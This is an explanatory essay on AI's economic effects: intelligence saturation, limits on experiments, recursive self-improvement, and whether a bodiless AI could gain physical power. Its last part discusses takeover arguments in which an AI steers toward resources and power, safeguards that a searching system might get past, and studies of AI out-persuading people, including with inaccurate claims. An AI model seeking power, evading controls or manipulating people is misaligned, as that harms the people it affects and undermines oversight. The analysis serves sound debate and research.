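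Easier substitution between the sectors has opposite effects on output and wages. If people were willing to replace in-person services with virtual ones, cheap AI could raise output much further, but physical workers would lose the protection of being hard to replace. When Kording and Marinescu raised the elasticity of substitution to 1.33 and let AI capital double every two years, wages fell before AI had taken over every intelligence task. After that they grew again, and in this case they have no upper limit.

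Kording and Marinescu suggest slowing automation and subsidising investment in physical capital, such as construction, to soften a fall in wages. The subsidy seems safer, because more physical capital raises both output and wages in the model. Slowing automation would reduce output to prevent a fall that happens only under some assumptions.

### When the physical side can grow

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) start from a similar division in *Hardware and Software* but reach a much more dramatic forecast. They argue that all production needs physical action and instructions for it. They call whatever performs the action hardware, including machines and human muscles, and whatever supplies the instructions software, including human thought and computer programs. People and machines can replace each other within each group, but hardware and software are complements, with an elasticity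 of substitution below 1.

Mechanisation here means replacing muscles with machines, which began on a large scale around 1800, while automation means replacing human thought with programs, which began around 1980. Workers who lost physical jobs in the Industrial Revolution could move into new ones that needed thought. Some people take comfort from that history, but it is little guide to what happens when machines can think too.

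Growiec and colleagues share Kording and Marinescu's view that physical action and thought are complements, yet they expect full automation and growth about ten times as fast as today's. The main reason is that they let the physical side grow. Once programs can supply all the instructions, an economy can build more machines without needing more people to direct them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same framework, shows that output then becomes roughly proportional to the stock of machines:

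$$Y \approx cK$$

Here K is physical capital, including robots and computers, and c is the annual output of one unit of capital. Twice as many machines produce twice as much, and part of that output goes into building more machines.

The two groups also classify computers differently. Kording and Marinescu count a new data centre as AI capital in their intelligence sector, while Growiec and colleagues count it as hardware, like a bulldozer. A forecaster who hears that "physical capital" limits growth therefore has to ask whether the term includes chips, which companies have been adding far faster than bulldozers.

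Full automation would not by itself make growth ten times as fast. Suppose an economy saves 25% of its output, 5% of its machines wear out each year, and its capital is worth three years' output, so that c is one third. Capital and output then grow by 25%/3 − 5%, or about 3.3% a year. To grow by 30% a year with the same saving, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.40 of output a year, about four times as much. Better software could raise c, but only up to a ceiling if hardware and software are complements. In that case, intelligence saturation also limits the faster-growing economy, but by limiting output per machine instead of total output.

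*The Economics of p(doom)* also describes an economy that automates only some mental tasks. The remaining human thinking becomes the bottleneck, and growth accelerates by far less than tenfold. Even decisions by managers and politicians would be enough to hold it back. Avoiding the bottleneck would mean automating those decisions too, which is a demanding condition and a reason to expect slower growth regardless of progress in robotics.

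The divisions also affect who gets paid. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), physical capital's share of income tends towards 100% once AI can do every essential mental task. The shares of human thought and AI software both tend towards zero, because software is cheap to copy and owners of scarce machines can charge more. The paper adds that a shortage of robots and other effectors might help manual workers for a while, since human hands may take longer to replace than brains. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, manual workers never lose that advantage.

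Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that workers' savings help finance investment, so automation that cuts wages too quickly can undermine its own funding. They define "breakaway" as the point where savings from the income of physical capital and AI can alone pay for continued automation. Suppose continued automation takes $25 billion of investment a year. If the owners of machines and AI earn $40 billion and save half, they supply $20 billion and workers must supply the other $5 billion. Breakaway comes when the owners earn $50 billion, because half of that covers the full investment.

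Breakaway doesn't determine what happens to wages. Adding AI workers always increases the savings available for automation, but it lowers people's total income from work only if AI replaces people easily enough. That total can fall even while average pay rises for those who still have jobs. If 100 workers earn $50,000 each and automation leaves 60 of them earning $70,000, average pay rises 40% but total pay falls from $5 million to $4.2 million.

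### A date for automating physical work

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that anyone can run on a website, links investment and growth in a loop. In the model, investment buys computing power and research, which let AI take over more tasks. Automation raises output, part of which pays for further investment. Building up capital quickly costs extra, and users can add a resource in fixed supply, such as land.

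All the tasks in GATE lie on a single scale, and AI takes over more of them as computing grows. Epoch AI acknowledges that this leaves out differences between manual and mental tasks. A user who thinks robots will come late can delay full automation in the model by raising the amount of computing it requires, but this treats a shortage of robot arms or training data as a shortage of chips.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) extends Pascual Restrepo's model of an economy in which AI can do any job with enough computing. In Restrepo's model, a person's wage falls in the long run to the cost of the computing that could replace them, and workers' share of income tends towards zero. Bara adds Moravec's paradox by assuming that physical work takes far more computing than mental work.

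His numerical example has two tasks, one mental and one physical, and a workforce that supplies a billion hours a year. He assumes that an hour of mental work takes 10¹⁴ FLOP and an hour of physical work 10²¹. The date comes from three steps:

1. Automating the physical task takes 10⁹ × 10²¹, or 10³⁰ FLOP a year.
2. The world starts with 10²² FLOP a year, so computing has to grow by a factor of 100 million.
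3. Computing grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year, which compounds to about 22%. Growth by a factor of 100 million then takes ln(10⁸)/0.2, or about 92 years.

The mental task needs only a tenfold increase, which takes 11.5 years. Workers' share of income falls to half at that point and to zero when AI takes over the physical task too.

The 92-year figure depends heavily on the growth rate. According to Growiec and colleagues, total computing devoted to the leading AI models doubles every six months. A billion hours is the work of only about 500,000 full-time employees, so the table includes a version with a billion physical workers.

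| Growth in computing | Years to automate physical work, 500,000 workers | Years, a billion workers |
|---|---|---|
| 22% a year | 92 | 130 |
| Doubling every year | 27 | 38 |
| Doubling every six months | 13 | 19 |

Computing could hardly keep doubling every six months for 13 years, because AI would run short of electricity well before then. But slower growth could still bring the date forward by several decades.

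The amount of computing needed is also an assumption, and Bara calls his parameters rough estimates. An hour of physical work at 10²¹ FLOP is about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, nearly 300 times Carlsmith's middle estimate for an entire human brain. Changing this figure by a factor of ten moves the date by 11.5 years at Bara's growth rate.

Bara seems to have mixed up units in his starting figure. His introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² FLOPS, which normally means FLOP per second, but his example uses 10²² FLOP per year. The yearly figure cannot be right, since xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 alone. A capacity of 10²² FLOP per second is about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year, and with that figure Bara's formula gives 6 years instead of 92.

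Six years is still not a good forecast. With the corrected starting point, the world's computers could do a year's mental work for all 500,000 people in ten seconds. If computing were the only obstacle, AI would have taken over that work long ago. Either Bara's figure for mental work is much too low, or automation depends mostly on other things, such as training data, reliability and firms' willingness to change. A shortage of data would be an even bigger problem for physical work, so a calculation based on computing alone can't predict when that work will be automated.

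Bara's other result doesn't depend on these numbers. If at least one essential physical task can never be automated, workers permanently keep a fixed share of income. He assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, however, so output has no ceiling. With physical work fixed and the two tasks weighted equally, output grows half as fast as computing. At his growth rate for computing, that is about 10% a year, several times today's rate, even though the economy always depends on human physical work.

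### Ways around the ceiling

Körding and Marinescu's ceiling is proportional to physical output, P, so doubling P doubles the ceiling. If thinking is plentiful and the elasticity is below 1, total output grows only as fast as P over the long run. Körding and Marinescu argue that P grows slowly. Capital in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. The average price of an industrial robot fell by around 5% a year, from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, although part of that drop is a forecast because their source dates from 2021. Construction is also slow, and they report in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* that manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average. AI capital that doubled every six months would grow about 19-fold in that time.

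A reader who commented on Kording, in *Intelligence saturation*, raised a serious objection to this. If robots are held back mainly by poor control programs rather than poor motors, cheap thinking would improve robots too, and P would grow along with I. Robots' trouble with unfamiliar objects and long tasks gives this some support, since the same arm might be far more useful with a better program. But cheaper robots would still need metal, motors and factories, and their programs would still need data about the physical world. Better control could raise P quickly at first by letting owners get more from the robots they have, but after that more robots would have to be built. Whether AI could speed that up by having robots build robots is a separate question.

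Kording and Marinescu accept that robots might eventually do physical work on a large scale. They reply that the sectors could be redefined, so that "physical" means whatever work still needs people and "intelligence" means whatever machines can do. The equations would still work, but the argument behind them would change. They originally justified the ceiling by saying that nobody can build a car out of computation. Under the new definitions, the ceiling depends on how much work only people can do. That amount is unrelated to the need for physical materials, and it might shrink to almost nothing.

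Some physical tasks can also become virtual. A video call can replace a business trip, and a patient can send a photograph of a rash instead of visiting a clinic. This reduces the weight on the physical sector even if the elasticity stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, cutting the weight from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the ceiling from 2 to 4. But going virtual can make the result worse. During the pandemic, pupils in American districts that taught online did significantly worse than those in districts that taught in person. That was emergency teaching without today's AI, so it doesn't show that presence will always matter.

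The elasticity itself could rise as firms find new ways to use cheap thinking. A warehouse built for human pickers may gain little from a better planning program, but its owner could design the next one around that program and use fewer people and less space. Growiec and colleagues make the related point that hardware and software are perfect complements if there is only one way to make something, but become somewhat substitutable if producers can choose among several methods. The ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1, so even a modest increase in the elasticity could matter more than a decade of growth in P.

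Some elasticities may not rise, however. Kording and Marinescu suspect that the remaining mental tasks will become harder to automate as automation proceeds, because AI takes over the easier ones first. People might then keep some well-paid intelligence jobs for longer, but wages would fall more abruptly in the last stages of automation.

### Employment and output so far

Studies of particular jobs have found that generative AI, which produces text, code and images, raises productivity by 15% to 56%. Across whole economies, the effects are much smaller. Kording and Marinescu cite Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 study of Danish administrative records, which found that workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, and found no effect on employment at firms that adopted them. In an American survey from August and November 2024, Bick and colleagues found that users of generative AI reported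 saving 5.4% of their time, or 1.4% averaged across all workers.

These small gains are consistent with intelligence saturation, as Kording and Marinescu say, but they are at least as consistent with slow adoption. The American average is low largely because only about a quarter of workers used the tools. A 5% gain in intelligence output is also far too small to cause saturation. In Kording and Marinescu's formula, starting from P = I with their weight of 0.2, it would raise total output by about 4%, close to the full 5%. Evidence of saturation would have to come from a place where thinking had become several times more plentiful and output had barely risen.

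Computing before AI comes closer to such a case. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's general-purpose computing capacity had grown by 58% a year since the 1980s, while the world economy took 20 to 30 years to double. Yet even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, information technology added no more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, according to the studies that Kording and Marinescu review.

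Yet a shortage of human thought may have been the main limit on growth in those decades. Computers could add up a company's sales but couldn't decide what it should sell. Growiec and colleagues' figures for the United States from 1968 to 2019 fit this explanation. Software, in their broad sense, grew faster than hardware, and people's skills and education contributed most to economic growth, followed by computer programs. If human thought was the main limit, AI that could do that thinking could raise growth much more than earlier computers did. The history of computing alone can't show which explanation is right.

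In September 2026, Growiec and colleagues still described AI's economic effects as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They blamed slow adoption, the need to reorganise work, and a common pattern in which productivity dips after firms adopt a new technology and rises later. But they relied partly on studies from 2025, so their assessment is weak evidence about the effect of the most recent models.

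The movement of workers gives an earlier warning than total output does. Kording suggests watching the share of people in physical jobs because, in the model, automation can't lower wages unless that share rises. It did not seem to be rising in 2025. Hampole and colleagues, whose work Kording and Marinescu discuss, found that demand for workers fell in jobs exposed to AI, but firms using AI grew faster and hired more people overall. Physical occupations such as preparing and serving food lost some of their share of employment because firms that didn't use AI grew more slowly.

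A rise in that share would not prove that wages were about to fall, since output might be growing faster. The share could also rise for unrelated reasons, such as an ageing population that needs more nurses. Economists could test saturation more directly by comparing prices and spending in the two sectors. If thinking and physical work are complements, people should spend a smaller share of their money on intelligence services as these become cheaper, and more of it on things like building work and care. The share spent on intelligence should grow despite its falling price if the two are substitutes.

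## How far thinking can replace experiments

Kording and Marinescu's ceiling on output depends on how much physical work people need. In research, better thinking might reduce that need, because a scientist who chooses experiments well can learn as much from fewer of them. Two essays from 2008 take opposite sides on how far thinking could replace experiments.

### Thinkism and the alien message

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" in *Thinkism* (2008) for the idea that a smart enough mind can solve problems just by thinking. He used it to criticise predictions that a machine smarter than people would quickly build still smarter ones and transform the world. In one scenario he quotes, such a machine works out how proteins fold in a few hours, orders some proteins by post, and two days later has a device that can build more advanced technology.

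Kelly replied that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading everything published, because scientists don't yet have enough data. Someone has to do experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years no matter how fast the experimenter thinks. A computer simulation can run faster than a real cell, but someone still has to test it against real cells. He expected AI to speed up science, perhaps a lot, but not to make instant discoveries.

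In *That Alien Message*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people make very poor use of the observations they already have. His story takes place on an Earth where people as intelligent as Einstein are common. Stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second for about seven weeks, and the 4.2 million bits form a picture. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. With a decade to study each one, scientists work out the geometry of the senders' universe and much of its physics. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could learn as much from a video of a falling apple. In his view, it would already be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame.

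Observations still matter in the story. The scientists have to revise their theory after the third picture, which is the first to show acceleration. Webcam footage of the falling apple also couldn't confirm general relativity. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's and Newton's predictions for the fall differ by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over one metre, which is too small for any webcam to detect. A brilliant thinker might come up with both theories but would need other observations to choose between them.

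Yudkowsky accepts that one yes-or-no observation can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. He objects only to the assumption that human scientists are anywhere near that limit.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 blood samples, exactly one of which is infected, and each test takes a day. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 days on average. A cleverer technician numbers the samples from 0 to 1,023, writes each number as ten binary digits, and mixes ten batches. The first batch contains a little of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a little of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The technician tests all ten batches on the same day, and the results give the binary digits of the infected sample's number. Nine tests couldn't guarantee an answer, because nine yes-or-no results distinguish only 512 possibilities,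 and nobody could get an answer in less than a day without inventing a faster test.

Better thinking can replace a great many experiments, but not all of them. In 2020, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, without a new experiment for each protein. That is closer to the scenario Kelly mocked than he might have expected. But AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over decades.

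### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these two. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from a little more of one input. For example, an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei asks how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon, and lists five things that can limit the benefit.

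| Limiting factor | Example | What more intelligence might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and one experiment often depends on the last | Develop laboratory methods that replace slow animal tests |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories but too little data from particle accelerators to choose between them | Help build a bigger accelerator sooner |
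| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies attracting one another by gravity can move chaotically | Predict only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, and people's habits | Help design better trials and rules |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit takes a minimum of energy | Nothing |

Chaos is the least obvious of these limits. If the error in a forecast grows tenfold every day, measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely gives only three more days of useful prediction.

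Amodei expects the other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he expects AI to find ways around many of them over time. His forecast for biology assumes millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The AI has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer and tell people which experiments to run. He thinks it would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

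He bases this on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks more talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, because the same few researchers often make several of them and many started as small projects with little funding. Some could also have come much sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on each other, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

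The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists in the 1980s had thousands of other odd facts about bacteria to follow up, most of which presumably led to nothing useful, so it is easier to see in hindsight that this idea was worth testing. With better judgement they might have picked out CRISPR sooner, but nobody knows how many failed experiments they would have avoided.

Amodei doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. He points to the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, and thinks a drug that works very well could go from start to finish in about a year. Treatments for ageing would take longer to test. He predicts that the human lifespan could double, but a trial that waited for people to reach 150 would take several decades even if it started with old people. He therefore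 hopes for biological markers that show early whether a treatment slows ageing. Researchers would still need long studies to confirm that a marker predicts how long people live, which supports Kelly's argument about ageing, the example he cared about most.

### A time budget

Suppose a research project takes ten months, of which six go on thinking and four on experiments that have to happen one after another. If thinking becomes instant, the project still takes four months, so it runs only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if thinking takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

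$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

| Change | Months of thinking | Months of experiments | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Thinking ten times as fast | 0.6 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Instant thinking and half as many experiments | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Instant thinking and a quarter as many experiments | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Thinking instantly saves little time compared with thinking ten times as fast. Choosing experiments better saves much more, so a tenfold speed-up is possible if today's researchers run four times as many experiments as they need. A laboratory can also run more projects at once. Ten teams that each finish a project in four months produce results 25 times as fast as one team that takes ten months, if the projects are independent and there is enough equipment.

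The same arithmetic applies when AI can do only some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most that unlimited computing could add if people still had to do the rest. If AI does 60% of the tasks and no task can make up for another, research capacity rises at most 2.5-fold, because everyone moves to the remaining 40%. The limit rises to 6.25-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing for experiments, which could lower both figures.

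### Mathematics

Mathematicians rarely have to wait for a physical experiment, so AI should help them sooner than it helps most scientists. Recent results fit this. In July 2025, the best AI score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. Even problems with known answers need careful checking, since Epoch AI's correction in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

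New theorems are harder to check because there is no known answer to compare them with. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

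Even when Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the claim in the manuscript. If an expert needed 40 hours for each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 14 years of full-time work. Human attention could become the bottleneck, though AI could help with checking too.

### Laboratory science

In biology, AI has contributed ideas and analysis while people or laboratory robots did the experiments. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that its system Robin had suggested an existing glaucoma drug as a possible treatment for a common form of blindness. Robin proposed the experiments and analysed the data, and people did the laboratory work. In 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and reported that the combined system had cut the cost of making a protein by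 40%. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures to achieve this, so AI made the experiments more useful but did not replace them.

It can be hard to tell how much of a discovery came from the AI. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in *The New York Times* gives a Copenhagen research group's account that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude started from years of other people's experiments, and the discovery would be poor evidence that thinking can replace laboratory work, even if the finding is new. A better test would give a model only published facts, record its prediction and then have an independent laboratory check it.

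Good advice can also fail because the person receiving it lacks practical skill. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of biology tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The core series was completed by 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of the others, a difference of one person. The combined results of individual tasks suggested that the models might raise the success rate about 1.4-fold, but the plausible range was from a decrease to more than a doubling.

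So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the models are now more than a year old. Still, the trial provided no evidence that written advice from those models could replace hands-on lab practice.

### Research on AI itself

AI research lies between mathematics and biology in how far thinking can replace experiments. An experiment usually means training or testing a model, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but they do need chips and electricity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

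*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that adding AI researchers could more than make up for research getting harder. It cites an estimate that keeping chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A company can add copies of an AI researcher much faster than a university can train people. But the copies would also need computing power for their experiments, and may have to share a fixed supply of it.

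In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers' work can substitute for computing. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and they estimated how strongly the companies responded by using more computing per employee. They found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that computing and researchers are good substitutes. If so, a large number of AI researchers could make rapid progress with the chips companies already have.

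Their other estimate assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of a leading model. The result was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that the two inputs are strong complements. More researchers would then add almost nothing without more of these large experiments.

The estimates conflict because they price the same computing differently, either by the FLOP or by the large experiment. If the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth while leading models grow to need 100 times as many FLOP, an experiment of that size costs ten times as much. During the period, companies devoted a growing share of their spending to computing. If computing is priced by the FLOP, it got cheaper and companies bought so much more that its share rose, as happens with substitutes. If it is priced by the large experiment, it got more expensive even compared with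 pay, yet companies still spent a growing share on it, as happens with an input they can't easily replace.

The data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile, falling to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. They call that result qualitatively similar, but in their model, a figure below 1 rules out a runaway improvement in software on fixed hardware unless ideas get easier to find, which they consider implausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along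 with the largest training runs.

Better thinking might reduce the need for large experiments. If a researcher could use a trial one-thousandth of the size to predict how an idea would work in a leading model, they could run 1,000 small trials with the computing power needed for one full-size trial. An AI that kept getting better at such predictions would need less and less computing power for each discovery.

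Two papers offer early evidence on how far thinking can replace experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) found that Anthropic's Opus 5.0 used its experimental computing more efficiently when it had more computing for thinking. A system designed to think even longer was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 at its highest setting, but it cost 53% more, and the uncertainty range of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent faster chips for its research projects, and the average review score of its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Poor experiment design was the main limit for that agent. The supply of computing could matter more as agents get better at design.

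### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

If AI improves AI research, better models could produce still better ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this would make progress keep accelerating with no additional people or computing. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

$$r \times u \times c > 1$$

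- *r* is the return to research, the percentage improvement in algorithms for each 1% increase in research effort. They put it at about 1, because algorithms and research inputs both seem to have grown threefold a year.
- *u* is the proportional increase in research effort when a model gains one point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.
- *c* is the number of index points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. They estimate 6.5.

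With these values, *u* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a gain of 16 points since early 2025, which is about 9% a point, compounded. To reach 15% a point, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

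Cunningham and colleagues therefore think the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Their conclusion is sensitive to the numbers. One estimate they cite is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research inputs, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7%, below their 9%. But they also think the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high, and a doubling would give only 4% a point. Faster work by engineers also raises total research effort by less than the speedup itself, because experiments take up part of that effort.

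Even a loop that passed the threshold could slow down again, because better code can use up a chip's spare capacity only once. Some improvements to algorithms also work only in very large models, so their benefits may not appear until a company has more computing power for training.

A direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper. Companies could also ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both. If managers expected little speedup from more researchers alone but a large one from both, that would suggest that computing for experiments was already the bottleneck.

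## Can an AI without a body gain physical power?

Even an AI that could improve itself would be a program, unable to move objects on its own. Some writers on AI risk expect a sufficiently intelligent program to gain physical power by getting people and machines to do its work. Others think people can decide how much access it has, however intelligent it becomes. Their forecasts differ largely because they disagree about which abilities count as intelligence and which count as power.

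### Intelligence that leads to power

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make the first case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe intelligence as a combination of predicting and steering. Predicting means working out what one will observe before observing it, and steering means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. A sailor predicts that the wind will shift, for example, and steers by adjusting the sails so that the boat still reaches the harbour. In outline, their argument is:

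1. A machine could become far better than people at predicting and steering in nearly every field.
2. Whatever its goal, money, computers and equipment will usually help it.
3. It starts with some way of affecting the world, even if that is only text that people read.
4. A good enough steerer can use this to get more resources, and use those to get still more.
5. So it will end up with great physical power, even if it started with almost none.

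Yudkowsky has long compared facing a much smarter AI to playing a much stronger chess program. You can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. In chess both sides start with the same pieces, and even the best program can't win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. A machine is in a similar position if it sits in a sealed room and nobody reads its output. The argument therefore depends on real systems starting with enough access to the world, and on people failing to take that access away in time.

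The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that intelligence brings power so reliably. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, and Patel adds that Stalin would be the most intelligent who ever lived. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and that training a model to write better code doesn't supply much of either. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business, rather than a single AI to outwit the world.

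The Stalin example compares people in very different positions. Legg and Hutter's formula uses almost the same definition but tests every agent in the same environments, so Stalin's army would count as part of the environment and would not raise his score. Under that interpretation, intelligence and power are separate, and the dispute is about how much power extra intelligence brings to an agent that starts with little.

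Intelligence often brings individual people little power. But Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones's claim that intelligence helps nations much more than it helps individuals, because smarter societies cooperate more. According to a reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, thousands of nearly identical AI copies could work together towards the same goals, combining a physicist's knowledge with a politician's social skill. If Jones is right, such a group might gain more power than one would expect from comparing AI to lone geniuses.

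### Limiting power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence. People today can move mountains and people 10,000 years ago could not, though their brains were much the same. The Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes Narayanan as saying that power belongs to an AI system and its environment together, and that people control the environment.

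He and Kapoor conclude that people can limit what AI does without limiting how intelligent it is. Organisations could audit and monitor systems, for example, or install circuit breakers that stop a system when its behaviour crosses a set limit. Under the rule of "least privilege", a program gets access only to what its task requires, so one that schedules deliveries could read the list of orders but not move money.

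*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, says that Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, but that they don't apply this forecast to superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually described. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, so the two sides also disagree about what AI can become.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on controls holding against a system that may search for gaps in them. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts on average, a system that makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A second safeguard, equally good and independent of the first, would cut that chance to about 0.01%. But the safeguards aren't independent if one trick defeats both, and a more intelligent system may be better at finding such tricks. People also have to keep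 the controls in place when a competitor could gain by relaxing them.

### Paying and persuading people

People are the most versatile means an AI can use to act on the physical world. A program with money could hire them as a firm does, though it would need a bank account and some way to earn. An employer could also give a program authority over its workers. If a warehouse lets a program assign its staff's work, the program can direct hundreds of people without having to persuade them.

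Persuasion could give an AI influence that nobody chose to grant it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on a milder kind of persuasion, with 6,923 participants.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI arguing for it, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. AI persuaders raised agreement by about 13 points relative to the control group, more than any group of human persuaders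 did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

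The AI's advantage seems to come largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. Part of the human disadvantage was therefore physical, because people have to type. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so a debater with a file of prepared answers might do better outside the experiment.

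The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a fundraising firm. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

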